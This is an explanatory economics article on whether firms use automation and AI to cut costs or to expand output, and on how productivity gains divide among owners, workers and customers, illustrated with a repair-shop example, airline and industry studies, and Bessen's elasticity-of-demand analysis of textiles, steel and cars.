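# Using automation to cut costs or to do better work: who captures the productivity gains

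## Productivity gains and the people who can receive them

A productivity gain is a rise in the value that a firm, an industry or a country produces from the same hours of work, machines and materials. Machine tools, computers and, lately, artificial intelligence have brought such gains, often by letting one person do in an hour what used to take much longer. A firm that buys labour-saving technology can broadly use it either to cut costs, by making what it made before with fewer paid hours, or to maximise excellence, by keeping its workforce and making more, better or new things. In both cases, owners may receive the gain as profit, customers as lower prices or better products, workers as higher pay or shorter hours, and the company that sold the technology as fees.

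Most productivity statistics measure only the size of the gain. In the 1960s and 1970s economists also regularly traced who received it, and CERC, a French research institution, did this for France's big public companies. Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah (2014) apply CERC's method to the United States in *Generation and Distribution of Total Factor Productivity Gains in US Industries*, and remark that researchers have since paid the question very little attention. AI has revived it. In *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem?*, Tholen and Westwood (2026) argue that discussions of AI raising productivity overlook who captures the extra output. They cite figures from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, showing that US productivity rose 92.4 per cent between 1979 and 2025 while hourly pay rose 33.6 per cent.

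### The accounts of a repair shop

Suppose a repair shop has 10 workers and does 100 repairs a day at $30 each, so it takes in $3,000 a day in revenue. It pays each worker $200 a day, or $2,000 in all, and spends $5 on parts for each repair, or $500 in all. The remaining $500 is the owner's profit.

Every dollar of revenue goes to someone. *Measuring Value Creation and Appropriation in Firms* (Lieberman, Garcia-Castro and Balasubramanian, 2017) expresses this as an identity, pY = wL + rK + mM, where p is the price of output, Y the quantity of output, w the wage, L the number of employees, r the return on capital, K the firm's capital, m the price of bought-in materials and M their quantity. Profit is part of rK, as the payment to the people who supply the capital. If one of these payments changes, something else in the equation must change too, so the accounts that show a gain can also show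 who received it.

Output per hour is the usual measure of the shop's productivity. The 10 workers put in 80 hours over an eight-hour day, so they finish 1.25 repairs an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the national figure in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked, including those of owners and unpaid family members. Output per hour can rise for reasons that have little to do with technology. The bureau lists the use of spare capacity, managerial skill and workers' effort among the influences on it.

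The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. After paying for parts, the shop has $2,500 to divide and its workers receive $2,000, so its labour share is 80 per cent. The labour share for American businesses outside farming was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947.

Two other amounts matter to the people involved but don't appear in the shop's books. One is consumer surplus, the most customers would have paid for a product minus what they do pay. In CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers*, part of an online economics textbook, a firm sells its product for $27,200, and each unit costs $14,400 to make. The 15th customer would have paid $34,000, a surplus of $6,800. The 24th would have paid $30,400, a surplus of $3,200. The firm earns $12,800 on each sale.

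Worker rent is the equivalent for employees. It is the part of a wage that exceeds the worker's outside option, which is what they could earn in the next best job available. The repair workers could get $150 a day elsewhere, so each has a rent of $50. This is a conservative estimate because it assumes that anyone who leaves immediately starts a $150 job. The "employment rent" in CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees* also includes the cost of being out of work. In its example, Maria's job is worth $10 an hour to her after allowing for the effort it takes. If she lost it, she would spend 44 weeks unemployed, at a value of $6 an hour, and then 112 weeks in another job at $9. Over the whole period, her present job is worth $54,600 and the alternative $44,520. Of the $10,080 difference, $6,160 comes from the time without work.

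### One tool, three uses

A new tool costs the shop $200 a day and doubles each worker's output. In use A, the owner keeps doing 100 repairs at $30 and needs only five workers, so the other five leave. In use B, all 10 stay and the shop does 200 repairs, cutting the price to $25 to find enough customers. In use C, all 10 stay and the shop still does 100 repairs, but the workers spend the freed half of their day doing each one better. The better repair is worth $15 more to a customer, but the shop can charge only $8 more because customers cannot judge the quality beforehand.

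| Dollars a day | Before | Use A | Use B | Use C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Repairs | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Price of a repair | 30 | 30 | 25 | 38 |
| Revenue | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| Wages | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Parts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Tool | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Profit | 500 | 1,300 | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| Change in profit | – | +800 | +1,300 | +600 |
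| Change for customers | – | 0 | +750 | +700 |
| Change for workers | – | −250 | 0 | 0 |
| Total gain | – | 550 | 2,050 | 1,300 |

In use A, the owner saves $1,000 in wages and pays $200 for the tool, so profit rises by $800. The five workers who leave each see their earnings drop from $200 a day to $150, a total loss of $250. That $250 is a transfer from the workers to the owner. Only the remaining $550 is new value, so an owner who looks at profit alone will overstate the gain from the tool.

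Customers gain in two ways in use B. The 100 existing customers save $5 each, or $500 in total. Another 100 people who would not pay $30 for a repair will pay $25. Their gains range from nearly $5, for someone who would have paid almost $30, to nearly nothing, for someone barely willing to pay $25. If demand falls evenly between the two prices, these new customers gain $2.50 each on average, or $250 in total. Textbooks draw this gain as a triangle under the demand curve. In Macmillan's *The Gains from Trade*, one triangle represents the consumers' surplus and another the producers', and the two together make up the total surplus in a market.

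Use C creates $1,500 of extra value for customers at a cost of $200. The shop collects $800 of that value through its higher price, and customers keep the other $700. If the choice were only between A and C, the owner would make $200 a day more from A, although C produces more than twice the total gain. If customers could see the quality and paid the full $15, C would raise profit by $1,300, as much as B does. B is best for the owner in this example because customers buy twice as many repairs after a modest price cut, and in many trades they would not.

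The workers' row is zero for B and C. All 10 keep their jobs and their $200, but nobody gets a raise, even though each worker now does twice as many repairs, or better ones. The owner doesn't need to offer a raise while $200 is still more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Something would have to force one, such as a union or a rival employer bidding for the same people. If the owner did pay each worker $20 more under use B, profit would rise by $1,100 instead of $1,300, and the total would still be $2,050.

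The labour share falls in all three cases, even in the two where no worker loses anything. If the tool is counted as a bought-in cost, like parts, the share drops from 80 per cent to 43 per cent in A, 53 per cent in B and 65 per cent in C. So a falling labour share is weak evidence that workers are worse off, though it shows that others have gained faster.

The shop could also shorten hours, though owners seldom think of this unprompted. It could do its 100 repairs by midday and send all 10 workers home on full pay. Profit would fall by $200, the cost of the tool. Each worker would gain half a day off, worth $75 at the going outside rate, or $750 for all 10. The total gain is $550, the same as in use A, because in both cases the tool frees 40 hours of work and nothing else changes. In use A, however, the owner gains $800 and the workers lose $250.

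The seller of the tool may gain too. The table treats the whole $200 fee as the cost of supplying the tool. If supplying it costs the seller only $50 a day, the other $150 is a gain to the seller, and every total in the table rises by $150. The seller might also charge more. Use A would stop adding to the owner's profit at a fee of $1,000 a day, and use B at $1,500. How much of the gain each party gets depends on competition and bargaining power, which the example takes as given.

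The table also leaves out everyone beyond the shop, its workers and its customers. If the 100 extra repairs in use B come from a rival, the rival's owner and staff may lose. There can still be a net gain when customers move to the more efficient firm. Lieberman and colleagues estimate that Southwest Airlines created about as much value by expanding and taking business from less efficient carriers as by improving its own operations, though the result is sensitive to their assumptions.

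### Measuring the gain in real firms

Output per hour is a poor guide to what happened at the shop. It doubles to 2.5 repairs an hour in both uses A and B, although they differ by $1,500 in total gain and by five jobs in employment. In use C it stays at 1.25 because the workers still complete 100 repairs in 80 hours.

Surplus accounting, the method that Boussemart and colleagues use, does better. An accountant values the change in everything the firm produces, subtracts the value of the change in everything it uses, and then works out who received the difference from changes in prices, wages and profit. Lower prices count as a gain to customers, higher wage rates as a gain to employees, and higher material prices as a gain to suppliers. For use B, the difference is $2,300 if the accountant values the extra repairs at the old price of $30, and $1,800 at the new price of $25. Boussemart and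 colleagues average the two valuations, which here gives $2,050, the same figure as in the table.

The calculation goes wrong for uses A and C. For use A it shows a gain of $800, all to the owner. It counts the five absent workers as a saving at their full $200 wage, but it leaves out their $250 loss because it measures employees' gains only by the wage rate, which has not changed for those who remain. For use C, an accountant who simply counts repairs would find a productivity loss of $200, the cost of the tool, and would record the customers as $800 worse off because the price rose. Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own airline figures, where their calculation treats the whole change as a price increase when a carrier improves its service and charges more for it. They recommend using price indexes that adjust for quality where it changes a lot. The gains from an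 excellence-maximising use that works through quality are the most likely to be missed.

With those limits in mind, their results for seven major US airlines between 1980 and 2010 show that customers received 83 per cent of the gains on average, mostly through ticket prices that fell about 2 per cent a year in real terms. Employees got 7 per cent, fuel companies 4 per cent, other suppliers 6 per cent and the providers of capital less than 1 per cent. The calculation is per unit of output, so it understates what the owners of a growing airline earned. Southwest's return on each unit fell, for example, but it carried nearly 39 times as much traffic in 2010 as in 1980 and was consistently profitable. A firm can also hand out more than it has gained. Eastern Airlines gained about 2 per cent in the 1980s but passed almost 40 per cent to its employees under pressure from unions, and it stopped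 flying in 1991.

The results for the whole economy look quite different. Across 63 American industries from 1987 to 2011, Boussemart and colleagues find that employees received 51 per cent of the surplus and firms' profits 38 per cent, while customers lost out through rising relative prices. Part of the difference arises because the study measures every price and wage against the general price level. When productivity makes goods cheaper across the board, wages buy more, and the gain is counted as going to employees instead of customers. The results for individual industries are closer to those for the airlines. About 51 per cent of an extra productivity gain went to the industry's customers, 47 per cent to its profits, and less than 6 per cent to its own employees. Workers in a fast-improving industry therefore benefited, if at all, mainly from lower prices or from pay rises across the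 economy.

"Employees" also includes everyone from cleaners to chief executives. Boussemart and colleagues note that top earners took most of the employees' gain in the last decade they cover, and that median household income fell relative to the mean.

The latest American figures suggest that owners are gaining more from productivity growth than workers are. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour outside farming rose 2.4 per cent and hourly compensation rose 0.7 per cent after inflation. Profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7 per cent. Total hours worked rose only 0.2 per cent, which looks like use B on a national scale, but the total would be the same if some firms were cutting jobs while others hired. Quarterly productivity estimates also change a good deal. The Bureau first put annualised growth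 for that third quarter at 3.6 per cent and revised it to 4.9 a month later.

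## Cost-cutting and excellence-maximising uses defined

A cost-cutting use of a technology produces the same output with fewer paid hours of work. An excellence-maximising use produces more, better or new output while the firm keeps or enlarges its workforce. In the repair shop, use A was cost-cutting, and uses B and C were excellence-maximising.

Both definitions depend on hours and output because the cost per unit doesn't distinguish the two uses. Wages per repair fell from $20 to $10 in both use A and use B, but in use B the owner kept paying for the hours the tool freed and sold what the workers made in them.

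Many firms will do some of each. The tool cuts the time the shop needs for its old 100 daily repairs from 80 hours to 40. If the owner keeps eight workers and does 160 repairs, 24 of the 40 freed hours go into extra repairs and the shop stops paying for the other 16, so the use is 60 per cent excellence-maximising. In general, the share of freed hours that a firm redeploys is (H₁ − H₀/g) ÷ (H₀ − H₀/g), where H₀ is the hours it paid for before, H₁ is the hours it pays for afterwards, and g is the factor by which the technology could raise output per hour at the old quality. The share is 0 in use A and 1 in uses B and C, and it rises above 1 if the firm hires.

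The shorter working day on full pay fits neither definition, since output and the wage bill both stay the same.

### Capability, use, aim and result

People who argue about automation often mix up what a technology can do, how a firm uses it, what the manager wants to achieve and what then happens to jobs. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, separate capability from use by imagining two businesses with the same AI. An established software company uses it to resolve support tickets, so each answer takes less staff time. An entrepreneur uses it to write the code for a new product. The company gets its saving quickly because it already has customers, a queue of tickets and a standard for judging answers. The entrepreneur soon has a working prototype but still has to make it reliable and find paying customers.

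*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models a firm that aims only to cut costs. The firm must complete a fixed number of decisions and chooses how accurate an AI system to use for them. A more accurate system saves more labour but costs more, so the firm looks for the cheapest combination of AI and labour. This describes a department with a set workload and budget reasonably well, but because output is fixed, the model cannot represent a firm that uses the savings to produce more.

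The definitions of cost-cutting and excellence-maximising uses leave out managers' intentions, because a manager's aim doesn't determine how automation ends up being used. A manager who only wants to lower costs may still need every worker because the cheaper product sells so well, and one who wants to grow may cut jobs when the new sales don't come. Firms' records also seldom show intentions, though they do show hours and output.

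What AI can do is also a poor guide to its effect on employment. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, find that employment rises 4 per cent with each standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI where the AI probably needs a human collaborator. They find no significant effect where AI can do tasks independently. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* finds that employment and sales at French firms rose after they adopted AI between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT. Even the occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI expanded.

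American firms also report far more use of AI than job cuts because of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) draws on a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped workers with tasks, and 2 per cent of firms had AI-related employment decreases. These decreases were more common at firms that had built AI into more of their business functions and spent more on it. After controlling for those two factors, workers' own use of AI in their tasks had no significant link to job cuts. According to a US National Academies summary of the survey, 71 per cent of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number.

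### Freed hours and the wage bill

A technology can reduce the labour needed for each unit of output without reducing what the firm spends on labour. The Belfer Center's *The AI Value Levers* makes this point after 30 interviews with executives about 22 applications of generative AI. Twenty of the 22 applications (91 per cent) reduced the labour needed for a task. The effect on the wage bill depended on whether the firm then cut staff or gave them other work. The executives came from the interviewer's professional network and discussed applications they thought successful, so the figure is weak evidence of how often AI saves labour in general.

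The digital chief of Aprio, an accounting and consulting firm, says that AI frees about 20,000 more hours every four months, roughly the working time of 30 full-time employees. The firm grew 16 per cent last year, excluding acquisitions, and intends to keep growing without adding people. This is an excellence-maximising use by the definition above, since the workforce stays and output rises. But the people Aprio would otherwise have hired are worse off. These lost openings are hard to count because a firm that grows this way announces no layoffs.

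Workers mostly fill the time they save with more work. Futurism reports that in research by the economist Anders Humlum, over 80 per cent of workers used the time AI saved them for other work and under 10 per cent took it off. In 2025 the job site Indeed surveyed more than 80,000 people in eight countries. According to HR Dive, they most often used the time for other tasks and projects, and commonly also to improve their existing work or do more of it. These findings don't establish whether the extra work was worth much to the employer, a question Humlum himself raises. A manager who decides that it wasn't can still cut the hours later.

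A company can also cut its wage bill before a technology frees any hours. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would lay off 4,000 people, nearly half its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, presented the layoffs as a way to get ahead of a change that would otherwise force gradual cuts over months or years.

### Automation, innovation and "so-so" technology

A technology automates a task when a machine does it instead of a person, and augments a worker when it helps them do the task better or faster. Neither term covers what the firm does next. A firm can augment 10 workers, find that seven are now enough and dismiss three. It can also automate a task and move the people who did it to other work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of workers surveyed in July 2026 said AI now handled at least one task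 that had previously gone to a colleague or contractor. Those tasks were automated, but the people who used to do them may all have kept their jobs.

The same technology can automate one person's work and augment another's. *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, gives the example of London taxi drivers, most of whom studied for three to four years to memorise the city's roads. Digital maps automated that skill and the drivers' wages fell. Maps and app-based dispatch also let almost anyone with a car offer the same service.

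Their model shows how this can raise workers' total pay. Production takes two tasks, one that needs a rare skill and one that anybody can do. Suppose there are three workers and only one has the skill. The skilled worker does both tasks and can earn up to $100 a day, while the other two earn $60 each outside the industry. When AI takes over the skilled task, all three can work in the industry. Each now produces $120, of which $30 pays for the AI, so each can earn up to $90 if employers compete for them. The skilled worker loses $10 and the others gain $30 each. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but they satisfy the model's conditions. If every worker had started with the rare skill, adopting the AI would only have lowered pay.

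The distinction between product and process innovation does not match the two uses either. OECD's *Concepts and definitions for measuring business innovation* (2018) defines a business innovation as a new or improved product or business process that differs significantly from the firm's previous ones and that the firm has put on the market or into use. The repair tool is a process innovation in both use A and use B. One firm's product can also be another's labour-saving process. Gong, a company in the Belfer Center interviews, sells software with AI features that write briefs and send follow-up emails for salespeople. These features improve Gong's product, and its customers can use them to sell more or to employ fewer salespeople.

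So-so automation, a term from Acemoglu and Restrepo, displaces workers while raising productivity only slightly. Daron Acemoglu's example in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* is the self-checkout till, where customers do the scanning that a paid cashier used to do. The term describes the size of the gain, whereas "cost-cutting" describes what the firm does with it. The repair tool is not so-so automation, because it costs $200 a day and saves $1,000 in wages. If it cost $950, the owner would still gain $50 a day by replacing five workers, but those workers would lose $250 between them, leaving the owner and workers together $200 a day worse off. So-so automation also gives a firm little chance to expand, because it barely lowers costs.

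### Five types of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, classify technologies by how they affect the value of workers' expertise. The three MIT economists call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their account, expertise earns a good wage when the economy needs it and few people have it. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

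| Type of technology | What it does | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at tasks they already do | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Automation | Moves tasks from workers to machines | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down |
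| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Up for entrants, often down for incumbents | Up or down |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic cabling | Up | Up |

Acemoglu and colleagues call technology unambiguously pro-worker only if it creates new tasks. A better cable stripper lets electricians do more, but if the price of installing cable falls faster than the amount installed rises, their earnings drop. A robot that installs cable makes their cabling expertise worthless wherever they work next, however much demand for cabling grows. A blood oximeter lets a technician take a reading that once required a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse to interpret it. This helps the technician but may reduce demand for the others. Fibre-optic cabling, by contrast, required people who knew how to plan and install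 it, and nobody was already making a living from that knowledge. In earlier work in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise find that automation always lowers the labour share and new tasks always raise it.

A tool's effect on the value of workers' expertise explains some reactions that the hours it saves do not. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Both save labour, but word processors reduce typing, while AI threatens to devalue the ability to write a story, which is what studios pay writers for.

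An excellence-maximising use can fail this test. Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and its output also grew enormously. But Acemoglu and colleagues regard most of these jobs as more work rather than new work, because people could learn them quickly and the pay was therefore low.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their framework with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, and their median pay was $79,000. They need specific training and federal certification to work unsupervised.

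The Aviation Maintenance Automator guides an uncertified person through an inspection or repair, using cameras and sensors on a hard hat. The worker needs only basic skill with tools and a willingness to follow directions. Airlines would then have no reason to pay for certified mechanics' knowledge, so pay would fall even if the airlines hired more people. The AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant works with trained technicians, suggesting tests, completing paperwork and helping them diagnose rare faults. It also helps novices reach expert level sooner, so experienced technicians may face more competition. AMT Liftoff trains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no established workers to displace, and supports them once they start. Acemoglu and colleagues regard the Automator as pure automation, the Assistant as a mixture much closer to pro-worker,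 and Liftoff as unequivocally pro-worker.

An airline could still use the Assistant to cut costs, by maintaining the same fleet with fewer technicians. It could use the Automator to maximise excellence, by inspecting planes more often with a larger, cheaper workforce. It would struggle to cut maintenance jobs with Liftoff, because it doesn't already do spacecraft work. A firm's freedom to choose between the two uses therefore depends partly on the tool's design.

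### Hard cases

Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, which a start-up developed with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It turns work orders into prompts, shows cleaners how to remove stubborn grease stains and checks by camera that the job is complete. Amazon Flex is the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little in technology. They think the intention differs, because the Companion's designers wanted to support workers' autonomy while Flex appears to centralise control. They acknowledge that employers may eventually find the Companion more profitable as a monitoring system.

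The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a guess about the software and concerns autonomy more than jobs or output. A company can expand while using an app that its drivers dislike, so an excellence-maximising use does not guarantee good working conditions.

Tools that let novices do experts' work are harder to judge because they raise some workers' pay and lower others'. Acemoglu and colleagues note that employment of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, but their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. They decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, though they concede that the new drivers who benefited now vastly outnumber the existing drivers who lost out.

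Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate how large these effects could be with AI. Their model separates "simplification", which lowers the skill a task requires, from automation and augmentation. With moderate AI progress, the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 per cent, mostly because of simplification. Average wages rise by 28 per cent. The occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative pay falls the most, because more people can do them. If less-skilled workers are slower to adopt AI, average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent, although the wage ratio still falls by 15 per cent. The model assumes that competition makes firms pay workers the full value of what they add, so it cannot show employers keeping the gain.

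Whether a use is cost-cutting or excellence-maximising depends on the firm's total hours, whoever works them. A taxi company that doubled its fleet with novice drivers would be making an excellence-maximising use of digital maps, even if its veterans' earnings fell. Whether workers as a group gained is a separate question, which requires weighing the entrants' gains against the veterans' losses.

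A cost cut can also lead to expansion when it opens a mass market. Outset, a start-up in the Belfer Center interviews, sells software that interviews people for market research and analyses their answers. Its chief executive says that customers have tended to do more research since it became cheaper. A research department might buy the software to save money but end up running twice as many studies with the same staff, which would be an excellence-maximising use.

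A firm's classification can change over time because customers take time to respond. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts the hours that firms hire by 4.6 per cent, before existing products reach their new scale and new ones arrive. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of one per cent and recover after about seven years. A firm that looks like a cost-cutter after six months may have become an expander after five years, so any claim about how a firm used automation needs to state the period.

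The expansion may also happen at a different firm. Esposito and Zhang find that American firms that already had employees before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs on net over the next 20 years, while firms that entered from 1978 onwards came to employ 45.7 million people. These figures cover the whole economy and do not isolate the effect of computers, but they show that total employment can grow strongly while established firms shrink. That growth may not help the people who lose their jobs at established firms.

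### Joshua Gans's objection

Joshua Gans, one of the economists behind *The Turing Transformation*, thinks the idea of pro-worker technology is confused because its definition contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to make that capability less valuable. Education does the same. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. Gans points out that nobody concludes schooling is bad for workers, yet Acemoglu and colleagues don't call expertise-levelling technologies pro-worker, because they have this same effect.

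"Paradox" is too strong, because the value of a skill depends on demand as well as supply. If a tool doubled the number of technicians who could diagnose rare faults, and airlines wanted three times as many diagnoses, the skill could become both more common and better paid. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that technologies outside their definition aren't necessarily undesirable, so education would count as ambiguous, not anti-worker. Gans is right, though, that "unambiguously pro-worker" is an odd standard to aim for, because it excludes any change that leaves a group worse off, however small the group, including some of the most beneficial changes in history. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that even Liftoff's trainees might object to a second version that let newcomers catch up with them.

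Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will be pro-worker. The examples in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* support this view. One is an AI search tool that finds earlier inventions for American patent examiners. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker if examiners use the time saved to make deeper comparisons, and merely labour-saving if they only do their existing tasks faster.

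The distinction between cost-cutting and excellence-maximising uses mostly avoids the paradox, as it counts hours and output and makes no claim about the value of a skill. Gans's argument becomes relevant when someone infers that an excellence-maximising use must be good for workers. A firm can keep all its staff, double its output and pay the most experienced people less because the tool has given everyone else their skill. Gans also wants economists to begin by identifying something that the market fails to price, as it failed to price pollution from fossil fuels, before they recommend steering technology. The same demand applies to any claim that firms choose the wrong use. (Gans's criticism of the policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose is a separate matter.)

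### The argument in four premises

The argument that a firm's objective shapes who gains from automation has four premises.

1. The same technology allows both uses. This is true of the repair tool and plausible for most AI software, which can answer the same questions with fewer staff or more questions with the same staff. It is less true of a tool like Liftoff, which has no existing jobs to cut.

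2. Firms have real room to choose. If customers would not buy more or better output at a price that covers its cost, a firm cannot expand for long, whatever its managers want. Rivals' prices may also force it to cut costs. In either case the objective would matter little.

3. The choice changes who gains. The repair shop's workers and customers both did better under use B than under use A. But no worker got a raise in any of the three uses, so the premise needs evidence about pay as well as jobs.

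4. What pays the firm can differ from what is best overall. If the most profitable use were always the one with the largest total gain, owners would find it without any help. In the repair shop, use A paid the owner better than use C despite its smaller total gain, partly because the owner did not bear the losses of the workers who left.

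## Demand and how far it lets a firm expand

One could object that firms have little room to choose between cutting and expanding, because an owner who wants profit simply follows demand. If so, anyone trying to predict what automation will do to jobs should study customers and ignore managers' stated goals.

### The elasticity rule

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in quantity sold when the price falls by 1 per cent. James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses it to derive a rule for employment. He assumes that labour is an industry's only cost and that competition pushes prices down to cost. If each worker makes A units a day for a wage w, the price of a unit is p = w/A. Customers buy D(p) units at that price, so the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers.

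If output per worker rises by a small percentage g, the price falls by about g per cent, so sales rise by about εg per cent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit also takes about g per cent less labour, so employment changes by about (ε − 1)g per cent.

In an industry with 1,000 workers, a 10 per cent productivity gain raises output by about 5 per cent and eliminates about 50 jobs if the elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5. If ε is 2, output rises by about 20 per cent and the industry hires about 100 people. These approximations are less accurate for large gains. If output per worker doubles and the elasticity stays constant, employment falls by 29 per cent when ε is 0.5 and doubles when ε is 2.

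Rapid technical change isn't in itself bad for jobs in the industry that adopts it, because faster progress leads to faster hiring where demand is elastic. Bessen makes this point against the common view that AI will cause unemployment because it is improving so fast.

The rule describes a whole industry, and a single firm usually faces more elastic demand because it can also take customers from rivals. If one shop cuts its price by 10 per cent, it might double its sales even though the town needs hardly any more repairs. This is one reason to be careful with evidence that firms grow after adopting AI. The French firms whose sales and employment both rose, for example, may have grown by taking customers from competitors that had not adopted AI.

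### What weakens the rule

Labour is rarely a firm's only cost, and a firm with few rivals can keep part of its saving as profit. Let s be the labour cost of a unit as a fraction of its price, and let θ be the pass-through, the fraction of the saving that reaches customers. The price then falls by only θsg, and employment changes by about (εθs − 1)g. Jobs grow only if the elasticity ε is greater than 1/(θs). If wages make up 40 per cent of the price, the elasticity has to exceed 2.5 when the firm passes on its whole saving and 5 when it passes on half.

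Bessen notes that technology can improve quality, customisation and speed of delivery, all of which can increase sales without a price cut.

Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. Customers who already have nearly all they want of something won't buy much more of it at a lower price, and economists call their demand saturated.

The rule fails if a machine does the entire job, because extra sales then require no extra workers. Bessen thinks complete automation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he finds only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. Before ChatGPT existed, he expected AI to automate only some of the tasks in most occupations over the following 10 or 20 years. That expectation looks much less safe now.

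### A demand curve for the repair shop

Suppose the repair shop can sell Q repairs a day at a price of P = 35 − 0.05Q. Before the tool, each repair costs $20 in wages and $5 in parts, so the daily profit is 10Q − 0.05Q², which is highest at 100 repairs. The tool halves the wage cost of a repair and adds a fixed $200 a day, so the profit becomes 20Q − 0.05Q² − 200. This is highest at 200 repairs and a price of $25, which is use B. The owner earns $500 a day more this way than by dismissing five workers, so profit alone is enough reason to keep all 10.

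The same demand curve gives a different answer for a tool of a different strength.

| Repairs per worker per day | Most profitable price | Repairs per day | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30.00 | 100 | 10 |
| 13⅓ | $27.50 | 150 | 11¼ |
| 20 | $25.00 | 200 | 10 |
| 40 | $22.50 | 250 | 6¼ |

A tool that raised each worker's output modestly would create jobs. One that doubled it would leave employment unchanged, and one that quadrupled it would eliminate more than a third of the jobs. This is because, as the price falls from $30 to $25, the elasticity of demand falls from 6 to 2.5 and wages' share of the price falls from two-thirds to two-fifths. The shop passes half of each saving on to customers, as any seller would with a straight-line demand curve, a constant cost per unit and no close rival.

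Now suppose the town needs only 100 repairs a day, whatever the price. Use B is no longer possible. The owner earns $200 a day more from doing the same repairs with five workers (use A) than from doing better repairs with all 10 (use C), although use C creates $750 more in total. Use A saves $10 in wages on each repair, so use C is more profitable only if the shop can charge more than $10 extra for the better work, and it can charge only $8.

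Cutting jobs is therefore more profitable where the quantity demanded is fixed and the seller can't charge enough for better quality. Insurance claims come close to this. Making claims cheaper to process doesn't cause more accidents, and most people choosing an insurer can't tell how carefully its staff will read a claim.

### Textiles, steel and cars

The American cotton and synthetic cloth industry employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Employment in steelmaking fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand, with trade mattering more from the mid-1990s. But the cloth, steel and car industries had all added jobs for decades before the decline, while their productivity was rising quickly. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose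 nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making it took roughly three times as much labour.

Bessen explains the rise and fall by supposing that people have many uses for a product and value some much more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a lot, while cloth for draperies is worth buying only at a modest price. When cloth is expensive, many uses are worth slightly less than the price, so a price cut increases sales a lot. When it is cheap, people already have cloth for almost everything they want it for, so a further cut adds few sales. Bessen proves that, for several common distributions of these values, the elasticity of demand falls from above 1 to below 1 as the price drops. His estimates for the three industries follow this pattern.

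| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

At an elasticity of 0.02, nearly the whole of any productivity gain turns into lost jobs.

Bessen's demand curves explain at least 98 per cent of the variation in consumption per person, but many smooth curves will fit a quantity that rises for a century and then levels off. He calls his elasticity estimates very rough, and his model leaves out close substitutes. Employment fell below his predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, which he attributes to globalisation.

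The main rival explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. Bessen replies that this can't explain why demand for cotton cloth, supposedly a necessity, grew so quickly in the nineteenth century. Prices also changed far more than incomes. Real GDP per person rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. The timing also fits his account, because consumption took off after particular inventions, namely the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913.

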